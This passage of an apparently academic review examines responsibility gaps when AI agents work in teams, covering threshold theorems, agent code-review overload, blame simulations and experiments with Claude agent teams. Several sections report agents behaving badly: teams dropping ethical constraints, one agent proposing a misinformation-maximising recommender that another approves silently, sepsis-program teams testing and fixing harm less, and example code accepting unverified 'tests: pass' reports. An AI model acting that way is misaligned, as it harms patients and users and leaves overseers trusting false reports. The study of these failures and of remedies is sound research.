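The paper tests the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, each with five people and five AI agents. Each agent's autonomy score was random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The networks were Erdős–Rényi graphs, which include each possible link with a fixed probability, in this case 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For each collective, the paper computes the compound autonomy, the threshold and the unassigned share of responsibility. It reports that in every collective with a mixed loop, without exception, some responsibility was unassigned when compound autonomy was above the threshold and none was unassigned when it was below.

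The program could not have found any violations, because it calculated the unassigned part as 1 − *n*(1 − *Λ*), or zero if that is negative. This is positive exactly when *Λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is the definition of being above the threshold. The program did not search for divisions of responsibility that meet the four conditions, and no simulated agent tried to predict what another would do. The program would therefore have found zero violations even if the lemma about foresight were false.

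The paper acknowledges that its experiments check only the model's internal consistency. Testing whether the model fits real systems would require estimates of autonomy from systems in use. The paper proposes to estimate executive autonomy from records of what people approved and rejected, and epistemic autonomy from how often people and agents make different predictions. These estimates would have to be accurate, since in the trading example an error of 0.03 in each score could put the firm on the wrong side of the threshold.

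Some of the reported results are also hard to reconcile with the method. In the densest networks, practically every AI agent belongs to a mixed loop, and the smallest such loop has two members. All five agents would therefore need a compound autonomy above 0.5 for the collective to exceed the threshold. With scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is less than one in ten thousand. Yet the paper reports an average unassigned part of 0.28 for the dense networks above the threshold. The program may not have done quite what the paper describes.

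### Foresight and chance

The lemma is the weakest part of the proof. Suppose an AI agent makes a yes-or-no decision that looks like a coin toss to everyone else. Its compound autonomy is close to 1, so according to the lemma, the others have almost no foresight of a bad decision. But the model defines foresight as the probability a party could assign to the outcome, and anyone can assign a coin toss a probability of one half. Two people with foresight of one half could share the whole responsibility. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the ordinary probability of the outcome, but this term disappears from the final limit without explanation.

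The lemma also has a problem in the smallest loops, which contain one person and one AI agent. Its proof assumes that each member must predict another autonomous agent. Here the AI agent has only the person to predict, and the model gives people no autonomy scores, so the proof doesn't limit the AI agent's foresight. Most of the random networks contain a loop of this kind.

Even if the lemma is correct, it only sets an upper limit on foresight, so it cannot prove that a legitimate division exists below the threshold. In the original trading firm, three members could each have foresight of up to 0.379. If they actually have 0.2 each, their shares can add up to at most 0.6. The paper rules this out by borrowing a condition from the legal theory of causation, which it takes to mean that the foresight of everyone who contributed must add up to at least 1. But that theory is about which acts caused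 a harm, not how well anyone predicted it. If the condition held in general, it would contradict the lemma above the threshold.

The four conditions can also conflict without any AI. Suppose three workers each take a shortcut on the same scaffold, and each knows it has a 10% chance of collapsing. If it collapses, each can bear at most 10% of the responsibility, so at least 70% is unassigned. This happens with no loop and nobody who is autonomous in the model's sense, despite the paper's claim that systems without mixed loops are always governable. A drunk driver who kills someone is an even simpler case. The chance of a death on any one trip is small, so the foreseeability bound limits the driver to a tiny share of the responsibility, and there may be nobody else to bear the rest.

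One possible reply is that foresight, as the paper specifies, concerns types of outcome rather than exact events. "Somebody gets hurt" is more probable than a particular collapse at a particular time. This helps a little, but many kinds of accident are improbable however broadly one describes them.

A better reply is that a party's foresight should depend on how well it knew the risk, not on how large the risk was. The three workers knew the odds exactly, so each could be fully responsible. This fits Thompson's view that executives can be responsible if they knew mistakes of a certain kind were likely. But the same reply applies to the traders. If they know that an agent's decisions are like coin tosses, they know the risk as well as anyone could, so their shares of responsibility need not shrink as the agent's autonomy grows. Defenders of the theorem would need to define foresight so that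 an unpredictable AI agent reduces it but an unpredictable scaffold does not.

They would also need to defend completeness. The paper argues that the law assigns every harm in full, and cites the rule that each of several wrongdoers can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But under that rule, two wrongdoers can each be fully liable, so their liabilities need not add up to 1. Nor must Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility and blame. The paper considers weakening completeness by requiring only a lower total, which raises the threshold. Dropping the required total altogether would remove the contradiction.

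### More changes than anyone can read

The second model, from *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), covers software teams in which agents write changes, automated checks test them and a person approves each one. It has no autonomy scores and does not depend on loops. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. They have capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum occurs when a decision goes ahead and nobody has both authority and capacity.

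Let *G* be the number of changes that need approval each day, and *H* the number that a reviewer can properly understand. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand each change before approving it. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor *τ*, the time per change falls below the minimum needed to understand it. Review then becomes a ritual, in which the reviewer approves changes without understanding them. They expect this where the organisation values speed, requires individual approval for each change, and has nobody responsible for changes in bulk.

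Much depends on what the reviewer does, as an invented example shows. Suppose the shop's reviewer has 360 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes to understand a change, so *H* is 30. The reviewer can give every change equal time, or read as many as possible properly and approve the rest unread.

| Changes per day | Minutes per change, if equal | Changes understood, if equal | Changes understood, if the reviewer reads some properly |
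|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| 240 | 1.5 | 0 | 30 |

If the reviewer spends equal time on each change, they stop understanding any of them once there are more than 30 a day. This is the abrupt transition that Romanchuk and Bondar predict, with a *τ* of 1. If the reviewer instead reads some changes properly, the fraction that nobody understands rises gradually from zero to seven-eighths. A sensible reviewer would also start with the changes most likely to do damage, though it may be hard to identify them without reading them.

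In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) builds a similar model in which review worsens gradually instead of failing abruptly. Review is adequate only if reviewers have enough total time to give every item the time it needs. Otherwise, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and reviewers miss more errors. Research that Naito cites on patent offices provides some evidence for this. Examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

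In Naito's model, reviewers with *s* times the capacity they need today can no longer keep up after ln(*s*)/ln(1 + *g*) years if their capacity stays fixed and the workload grows by a fraction *g* each year. With twice the necessary capacity and growth of 30% a year, that is 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% extends it to about five years. Naito calls the model uncalibrated and limits it to fields such as patents and court filings, where anybody can submit work. An organization that runs its own agents can tell them to produce less.

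### Do more checks make it worse?

After a failure, organisations often add automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes approval become a ritual sooner. A passing check takes seconds to read and a change takes minutes, so a busy reviewer with more checks to read will spend less time on the changes. Over time, the team gets used to reviewing this way and loses some of its ability to review differently. Even checks that work perfectly may not establish what the reviewer needs to know. The shop's tests correctly confirmed that the routine deleted older accounts, which was not what the employee wanted.

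More checks could equally have the opposite effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop's agents submit 60 changes a day, and new checks take over the routine part of the review, cutting the time needed to understand a change from 12 minutes to 8. The reviewer can now understand 45 changes a day instead of 30. But if the reviewer skips 50 of the 60 because they passed the checks, only 10 get a proper reading. Whether more checks help depends on whether reviewers use the saved time to read more changes or skip the ones that pass, and reasoning about limited time cannot settle which they will do.

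Older studies of software projects give mixed evidence on how automated builds, which assemble and test a project after a change, affect code review. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) analysed about 578,000 automated builds and found that reviewers left significantly more comments in projects with frequent builds than in those with rare ones. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) cites a study of 685 projects in which automated building and testing reduced review comments by about one per change. Fewer comments may mean that reviewers stopped paying attention, or that automated checks had already caught the trivial mistakes. Neither study measured whether reviewers understood what they approved, and both predate coding agents.

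*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that people treat test results as a substitute for reading code. It reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who use software agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers found agents' code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to take test results as a guarantee that it was correct. But they also set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it and watched it run. A developer who helped plan a change may understand it fairly well before the review begins, which Romanchuk and Bondar's model doesn't allow for. The interviews cannot show whether adding checks makes developers read less.

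Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, as Farrag and Saber (2026) point out in *Where Accountability Lives*. Their case study consists of short invented pieces of code. In one, the program that coordinates the agents treats a task as finished if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed at least twice. Another accepts a change if the agent's report contains the text "tests: pass", whether or not anyone ran the tests. Romanchuk and Bondar say they need neither empirical validation nor a value for *τ*, because the vacuum follows from their assumptions.

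That may be enough to show that a limit exists, since nobody can read an unlimited number of changes, but it doesn't show how close a particular team is to that limit. The volume of work is growing in places. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. Forecasting when a team will reach its limit would also require measuring how long reviewers take to understand a change and what they do when they run out of time.

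### Who answers for the unread changes

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. An organisation can limit how much its agents produce, which means giving up much of the speed it wanted from them. It can make somebody responsible for whole batches of changes or for the system as a whole. Or it can let the system release changes by itself and accept liability as an organisation. *The End of Code Review* (2026) also calls human review of agents' code a rubber stamp, and argues that agents can already do everything reviewers do, at least as well and more cheaply. If that is right, fewer faulty changes will get through, but someone will still have to answer for those that do.

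The second option suggests that a responsibility vacuum need not be a responsibility gap. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition depends on whether any one person had authority over a particular change and could understand it. A manager who sends 240 changes a day to a reviewer who can read 30 may not understand any of them, but should know that most will go out unread. By Thompson's standard, that is enough to make the manager responsible when one of them deletes the wrong accounts. The reviewer may also be responsible for approving at least 210 changes a day without understanding them, though pressure from the manager may be a partial excuse.

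## Rule-based simulations of blame and accountability

Unlike the threshold models, which calculate a limit from a few numbers, agent-based models simulate what each agent does, often over thousands of steps. Researchers have used them to study how blame changes a team and whether automatic penalties can restrain software agents. Most of the simulated agents represent people.

### Software agents sharing a resource

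*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) simulates software agents that draw on a limited resource, such as electricity or network bandwidth. The resource refills at every step, up to a fixed capacity. Agents communicate only with their neighbours in a small-world network, where most links are local and a few shortcuts connect distant agents. An agent that hoards the resource receives a penalty.

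An accountability framework monitors the agents. Its logging layer keeps timestamped records of each agent's actions, observations and rewards, so that an investigator can trace a bad outcome backwards. A norm detection module scans for harmful patterns, such as a cluster of agents that communicate unusually often or a sudden shift in rewards. When a pattern crosses a threshold, an intervention module changes an agent's rewards, imposes a rule on all the agents or refers the decision to a person.

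The paper tabulates 16 settings, six of which appear below. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when all agents have the same amount to 1 when one agent has everything. "Wider view" means that agents receive some information about the whole system as well as their own surroundings.

| Agents | Penalty | Wider view | Redistribution | Average reward | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | No | Yes | 81.20 | 0.117 |
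| 10 | 0.05 | No | No | 274.26 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes | 178.01 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.05 | Yes | No | 164.80 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | 239.59 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.20 | Yes | No | 4.28 | 0.037 |

The last two settings differ only in whether the system redistributes part of the resource, yet the average reward falls from 239.59 to 4.28. With the lower penalty, the same change makes little difference to 50 agents, and in the ten-agent setting it more than triples the reward. Alqithami ran each setting several times but does not report the spread of the rewards or explain the collapse, so the rules or a few unlucky runs could be responsible. Inequality is also a poor guide here, because the Gini index is only 0.037 at a reward of 4.28, when the agents were almost equally badly off.

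Neither output measures accountability. The paper names a responsibility measure, R(Aᵢ), meant to capture each agent's contribution to an outcome, including indirect influence. But it gives no formula and reports no values for R(Aᵢ), so the results cannot show whether the framework identified the right agents.

According to the abstract, the experiments used up to 100 agents, and interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations. However, every setting in the table has 10 or 50 agents, and the paper's discussion of limitations gives the same two numbers. The table does not count cases of collusion or hoarding. It also includes no runs without the framework, so readers cannot tell what the framework prevented.

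### Finding planted culprits

Alqithami's *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a longer version of the work, fixes several of these problems. It reports 87,480 runs with 10, 50 or 100 agents, including runs without the framework, and calculates responsibility scores. The runs use two games, one in which agents share a resource and break a norm by taking too much, and another in which they pay into a common pot and break a norm by paying too little.

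To calculate the scores, the framework first links two events if a statistical test shows that the earlier one helps predict the later one. It then traces every path of links from an agent's actions to the harmful event. Each extra link multiplies a path's weight by 0.8. An agent's score is its share of the total weight, so the scores add up to 1.

Suppose we leave out the testing agent, and the shop's reviewer is one link away from the release of the faulty routine, the coder two and the planner three. The reviewer then gets 41% of the responsibility, the coder 33% and the planner 26%, although the problem started with the planner's paraphrase. The linking test would also be hard to apply to the shop, because it needs a long series of similar events and the accounts disappeared only once. Like the Shapley value, the scores can never show a responsibility gap.

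Alqithami tested the scores by making some agents misbehave from step 200 onwards. When 10% of the agents were saboteurs, the agent with the highest score was one of them 97% of the time, excluding cases where the framework produced no score. The median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. Few models of responsibility are tested against a known answer in this way. But the test shows only that the scores can find saboteurs, not that they would work in a case like the shop, where no agent was a saboteur.

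The framework reduced norm violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, though the median reduction was only 11.9%. Alqithami also switched off parts of the framework to see which mattered. The table gives the results for 50 agents sharing a resource, with no planted culprits.

| Version | Violation rate | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 0.754 | 0.141 |
| Detection only | 0.754 | 0.141 |
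| Penalties only | 0.754 | 0.141 |
| Patches only | 0.627 | 0.156 |
| Everything except responsibility scores | 0.754 | 0.141 |
| Full framework | 0.626 | 0.156 |
| Fixed limit on every agent | 0 | 0.103 |

Penalizing agents in proportion to their responsibility had no effect. All of the improvement came from patches, which override an agent's choices when those choices would break the norm. Yet the paper concludes that local penalties are enough to contain the harm. The full framework had no effect without responsibility scores, presumably because it had no way to select which agents to patch.

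A fixed limit on every agent did better than the framework on violations, inequality and total reward, and it requires no theory of responsibility. Alqithami treats this limit as an ideal benchmark. Designers can use it only when they can specify the harmful action in advance, which nobody at the shop had done. The framework also became less effective in larger groups, reducing violations by 1.5% with 500 agents and no culprits.

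This whole design could run on AI agents as they are, because logs, statistical tests and patches don't depend on an agent feeling fear or shame. But the simulation doesn't include delegation. Each agent makes its own requests, and none hands work to another.

### Blame as a way of choosing who leaves

Models of human groups usually assume that somebody gets the blame and examine how this affects the group. Schein, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Praise-Many, Blame-Fewer*, began with seven studies of 1,052 people. In all seven, people spread credit for a success more widely than blame for a failure. After two basketball games between rival universities, for example, students held 60% of the winning players responsible for a win and 41% of the losing players responsible for a loss.

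One study used a scenario resembling a delegation chain, in which a chief executive consults a senior adviser about a risky investment and orders a mid-level employee to oversee it, and a junior employee prepares the paperwork. Participants held an average of 2.81 of the four people responsible if the investment succeeded, but 1.77 if it failed. The chief executive got about as much blame as credit. The proportion of participants who held the junior employee responsible was 44 percentage points lower after a failure than after a success.

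Schein and colleagues then built an agent-based model to find out whether blaming fewer people helps a team. Twenty groups of 150 agents compete in random pairs for 10,000 rounds. Agents differ in skill, and total skill and some luck determine which group wins. The winning group praises a fixed fraction of its members and the losing group blames a fixed fraction. Half of these choices reflect performance and the rest are random. Praised agents have an 86% chance of staying in the group, compared with 15% for blamed agents. A newcomer from the original pool replaces any agent that leaves.

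Groups became most skilled when they praised about 80% or more of their members after a win and blamed 30% to 40% after a loss. A strong group that blamed nearly everyone after one unlucky defeat lost most of its good members and replaced them with mediocre ones. If blame also made the remaining members improve, the best fraction to blame rose to between 35% and 50%.

The model's only outside data are the two chances of staying, which come from the sixth study. Participants in that study believed they were playing a word game with strangers and could remove teammates before the next round. The researchers did not compare the simulated groups with real teams, and they describe the model mainly as a tool for building theory.

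Blame works in this simulation by changing who is in the group, so it could work on agents without feelings. The operator of a pipeline could replace agents that fail, but the benefit depends on differences in skill. If the shop replaced its coding agent with a copy of the same model given the same instructions, the copy would probably make the same mistakes just as often. The simulation also can't be used to study gaps, because a losing group blames the same fraction of its members whether or not anyone was at fault.

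### Blame that has little to do with fault

In other simulations, agents blame whoever is convenient. *An agent-based model of scapegoating*, which Carlos Paes published in the online library CoMSES Net, follows René Girard's theory that a group under stress can restore peace by turning on a victim. Between 30 and 100 agents form a small-world network. A shared source of stress raises their tension, which they pass on to their neighbours. When an agent and all its neighbours reach the maximum tension, that agent accuses another, preferably an isolated one, and others may support the accuser. Once more than a tenth of the agents are accused and an accuser has supporters, the group expels one of the accused and the tension subsides.

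Paes removed each rule in turn to see what it contributed. Without the accusation rules, tension stays at its maximum and most agents die, whereas with them tension stays low and only a few agents suffer. This result is partly built in, because one rule makes an expulsion relieve tension. Less obviously, the agents' reluctance to form new ties determines whether an expulsion happens at all, and their scepticism determines when. Paes also tried six starting networks and compared the results with a null model, a random version that shows what would happen without the proposed mechanism.

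CoMSES Net's 2025 description of the model mentioned real data only as a possible extension. A release that accompanies a manuscript from November 2026 adds daily data on eight anonymised episodes of online hostility. CoMSES Net's page describes this release but lists only two older ones for download, and it does not report how closely the simulation matches the episodes. Even a close match would only be evidence about how hostility rises and falls, because the model has no variable for whether an accused agent did anything wrong. Yu (2025) goes further by assuming that everyone is innocent in a network game where a leader facing a crisis picks someone to blame and opinions then spread.

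Software has no obvious equivalent of this tension or of the relief that follows an expulsion, but the people who run a pipeline do. After a public failure, they may find it convenient to blame an AI agent or a junior reviewer.

Sobkowicz's *Dilbert-Peter model of organization effectiveness* (2010) simulates a hierarchy of about 800 employees. Each has a level of ability and puts some effort into self-promotion, which reduces their real output but makes it look better. The organisation promotes people who appear to perform best and sometimes fires those who appear to perform worst. In one variant, a manager about to be fired can pass the blame to a subordinate, and the chance of success equals the manager's level of self-promotion.

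Sobkowicz ran each combination of settings 8,000 times and found that blame-shifting had only a minor effect on the organisation's overall output. However, it kept weak but politically skilled managers in their jobs longer. A modeller who looked only at output would conclude that blame-shifting is almost harmless, even though the wrong people are being fired. The averages of reward and inequality in Alqithami's first paper could hide the same kind of injustice.

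Sobkowicz based the model's settings on experience of companies and on the *Dilbert* comic strip, which Sobkowicz considers more realistic than official company reports, and calls the model "a mathematical toy". Its managers shift blame to keep their jobs, and it is unclear whether an AI agent would have a similar motive. But promotion by appearances does not require a human motive. A planning agent that chooses coding agents by their own reports of success will favour those that report well. Sun cites work by Prakash (2026) in which assigning tasks by quality failed badly when nobody could verify the agents' reports about themselves.

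### Errors passed down a line of workers

Among models of people, CoMSES Net's *Emergent Collapse and Resilience in Sequential Task Networks* (Antonis Chatzipanagiotou, August 2026) is the most like a pipeline. A team works through a fixed sequence of 15, 30 or 45 tasks. Each worker has a chance of making a mistake, set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the standard settings. If a manager notices the mistake, they ignore it, correct it or punish the worker. Workers sometimes notice their own mistakes and may then be more careful for a while. Bad treatment builds up resentment, which leads to resignations and can make the whole team collapse.

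The model measures completed work, errors, resentment, resignations and the time until collapse. Close monitoring with punishment gets a lot done at first but makes collapse more likely than any other policy. Close monitoring with correction gets as much done and keeps the workers. The published description mentions no data from real workplaces.

Resentment and resignation are human reactions, and without them correction and punishment would differ much less. The findings about errors are more useful for AI agents. The number of errors depended mainly on how error-prone the workers were and how hard the job was, and much less on the manager's policy. A temporary improvement after a correction also has a rough parallel in a language-model agent, which may lose what it was told when its session ends.

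*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for how much of what the user wanted is lost along a chain of AI agents. If each hand-off loses a fraction *ε*, the total loss after *k* hand-offs is 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. At 3% per hand-off, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten loses about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, and the formula also assumes that later agents cannot recover what was lost. The paper recommends that at least one agent in a chain check the result against an independent source. In the shop example, that source could have been the employee's original message.

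### Bystanders who fear embarrassment

None of these models includes behavioural diffusion, in which an agent takes less care because others are present. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) models this directly for people in ambiguous situations without physical danger, such as deciding whether to offer a bus seat to someone who may be pregnant.

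Each person in their model expects to feel pride if the offer is well received and embarrassment if anyone disapproves. If each of *N* people has a chance *r* of disapproving, the chance that at least one does is *s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. A witness steps in if 1 − *s* is greater than *xs*, where *x* is how many times stronger the embarrassment is than the pride. If *x* = 2, a witness steps in only when *s* is below a third. When *r* is 12%, *s* is 32% with three witnesses and 40% with four, so adding the fourth stops this person from helping.

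Values of *x* vary from person to person, so the fraction who help falls gradually as the group grows. Nobody in the model thinks the duty is shared, so the effect doesn't depend on diffusion of responsibility in Darley and Latané's sense. In an extended version, people learn from the reactions they get or witness, which makes the effect worse.

Ng and Clifton compared their models with a database of 42 experiments and observational studies, far more outside evidence than the other simulations have. But they took the values of *x* from research on gambling with money, and they acknowledge that embarrassment may work differently.

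An AI agent presumably does not get embarrassed, but a penalty for false alarms during training could have a similar effect. The shop's testing agent might then stay silent when it is unsure. To reproduce the bystander effect, the expected penalty would also have to grow with the number of agents or people who receive the alarm. Experiments on language-model agents could measure this.

### Simulations of delegation itself

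Very few rule-based simulations from 2025 and 2026 have AI agents that delegate to other AI agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, covers related game models in which people delegate their decisions to artificial agents. In one of them, choosing a ready-made agent works out best in the long run. Experiments suggest this may be because people who have delegated cannot change course mid-game when another player annoys them. These models measure how well groups cooperate but do not address who is responsible when they fail.

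*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) presents the closest match, a mathematical model in which agents can act alone or hand their decisions to a self-interested "centre". The centre spreads a fixed cost over its members but can also exploit them. In the model, a group is accountable if the centre does at least as well by treating everyone fairly as by exploiting one member who might leave. This is narrower than the usual sense of accountability, because the centre never has to explain itself to anyone.

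Members of larger groups each bear a smaller share of the cost, but the centre has less reason to behave well. Suppose the shared cost is 100 per round. If one member leaves a group of five, the cost to each of the others rises from 20 to 25. If one leaves a group of twenty, it rises only from 5 to 5.26, so the departure barely affects the centre.

The centre behaves well if

αδᴸκ / [*m*(*m* − 1)] ≥ *d*(1 − δᴸ),

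where *m* is the number of members including the centre, κ the shared cost, *d* the centre's gain per round from exploiting one member, *L* the number of rounds before that member can leave, α the chance that the member notices and does leave, and δ the chance that the game continues after each round. Take κ = 100, *d* = 1, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, which are invented figures. If members can leave after every round, a group of up to 21 is accountable. If they must stay for four rounds, the limit is 10.

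Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also ran simulations with 30 language-model agents, in which groups repeatedly grew, exploited their members, broke up and re-formed. They used their formula as a baseline for these simulations and did not test it against any existing system of agents.

The mechanism requires only that members be self-interested and able to leave, so in principle it could restrain AI agents. But agents in an ordinary pipeline, such as the shop's coder, cannot leave a planner that gives them misleading instructions, so α is zero and the mechanism cannot make a group of any size accountable. The formula also assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, whereas a pipeline's operator can usually start another copy of the agent within seconds.

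## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

The simulations described so far rely on assumptions about how agents behave. Researchers can test whether language-model agents take less care in groups by giving the same model the same task alone and in a team, then comparing the results.

### Better for business, worse for ethics

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with individual agents on 12 tasks where business goals conflict with ethics. In ten of them, agents with roles such as research director or cost analyst emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. Each client's problem came from a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a task based on the case against Countrywide Financial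 for discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a manager and several coders wrote software.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. A language model graded the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals blind also scored teams lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals.

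The transcripts suggested some reasons. Managers split the work into narrow parts, and ethical constraints on the whole job got lost. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no answer, and the others then stopped writing to them. In one run, an agent working on a news recommender devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the plan without comment. From reading the transcripts, Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent assumes ethics is somebody else's job, but they did not measure how often this happened.

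### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Aligning AI Teams*. Their standard team has one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divides a programming job into eight parts and gives one to each coder. The coders work in a shared folder but cannot message one another.

In the main task, the team writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, and the instructions say that a missed case is fatal. The agents get 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers test the finished program on another 100, of which 28 are sepsis cases. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both, because treating more than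 14 of the 100 patients exceeds the cost limit, and catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445.

The safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases the program catches. A second task asks for a program that picks 50 news articles with many views and little misinformation, and its safety score is the percentage of picks that are not misinformation. (The targets for this task were out of reach even separately. Only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine, so at least 10% of any full list was misinformation, and the limit was 5%.)

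The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. The table shows how many percentage points lower a team's safety score was than a single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most on the hospital task and the least on the news task. Anyone who had tested its teams only on news would have badly underestimated the danger in the hospital.

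Extrapolating from older models would also have failed to predict that Opus 4.6 would lose 35 points in the later study. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 in their own version of the sepsis task, the gap shrank from 15 points to less than one, which might have suggested that newer models were solving the problem. The two studies organised their teams differently, so the model may not be the only reason the results differ.

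A team that misses more cases also saves more money, which it was instructed to do, so a low safety score is not exactly a mistake here. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard because that agent saw the whole problem when it made the trade-off.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

To correct a dangerous program, agents have to run the finished version on real data, notice that it misses patients, and try to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent in a run had done each step. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program and discovered harm less often than single agents did. When teams discovered harm, they were also less likely to attempt a fix.

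This result is worse than Darley and Latané's, in which the victim's overall chance of getting help by the end of the seizure hardly changed in larger groups. Here, the chance that any agent ran a test fell, even though a team of nine has nine agents who could run one.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups is explained by what happened in between. They fitted four regressions to 1,054 runs. The first compares single agents with standard teams, controlling only for the model used, and each later regression adds one more behaviour. If a behaviour explains part of the single agents' advantage, the advantage should shrink when the regression includes it.

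| Behaviours included | Single agent's advantage in safety score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.241 |
| Testing | 0.184 |
| Testing and discovering harm | 0.168 |
| Testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix | 0.039 |

The three behaviours together account for 0.202 of the original 0.241, or 84%, and the remainder is not statistically significant. The estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval for the explained part runs from 0.108 to 0.295.

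Most of the reduction comes from the last step, which is not very surprising, since an agent that sees missed patients and tries to catch more of them will usually end up with a program that does. The analysis is good evidence that teams did worse because they repaired less, but it does not show why. A coder may stay within its own module because the manager told it to write that module, without assuming that a colleague will look after the patients. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, but it still counts as behavioural diffusion because the same model would have dealt with the harm if it had been working alone. They distinguish this from the formal diffusion that Naumov and Tao study, and say that Naumov and Tao's theorem does not predict the experimental results.

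The researchers randomly assigned the team arrangements but not the testing, discovering or fixing, so the 84% is not a causal share either. A manager that happened to write careful instructions could have caused both more testing and a safer program.

The annotation is another weakness. Sonnet 4.6 had each run's outcome before it read the transcripts, so it may have searched more thoroughly for lapses in runs that ended badly. The researchers tried to limit this bias by requiring a word-for-word quotation for every behaviour the model recorded. They do not report a comparison with human annotators.

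The explanation also works much less well for news, where the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, a result just short of statistical significance. Agents in standard teams discovered harm in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. The behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Most of what teams lost on news must therefore have had some other cause.

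### One agent in charge of safety

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team to improve safety. In one, the manager made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out safety requirements for the whole program before dividing the work. The table gives the average gain over the standard team, in percentage points of safety score, and how much of the sepsis gain the three behaviours explain.

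| Change | Sepsis gain | Explained by the three behaviours | News gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

Only the combination of document and lead reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level on sepsis. On news, the combination brought teams within a few points of that level for every model but Opus 4.6. A lead alone was less reliable, raising the sepsis score by 79 points with Mythos Preview but not at all with Opus 4.1. The document hardly changed how often agents tested or discovered harm, and it seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

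The researchers also checked whether the remedies merely reminded agents that safety mattered. They ran single agents with two extra sentences about safety in their instructions and included those results in the range that a repaired team had to reach.

The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers instructed reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

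It also did not work to tell every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem it saw, whoever had caused it. Giving much the same duty to one coder worked far better than giving it to all eight. Of the study's results, this looks most like a bystander effect.

In the shop, a second reviewer would probably have seen the same passing tests as the first. A safety lead who had the employee's original request could have run the routine on a copy of the customer database and noticed that it would delete the records of customers who had logged in that week.

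### Other models and other kinds of team

All of the models in *Aligning AI Teams* belong to one family. Shen and colleagues also tested two models from OpenAI and found no comparable gap. This is weak evidence that other families don't have one, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't send the team's emails in the right format.

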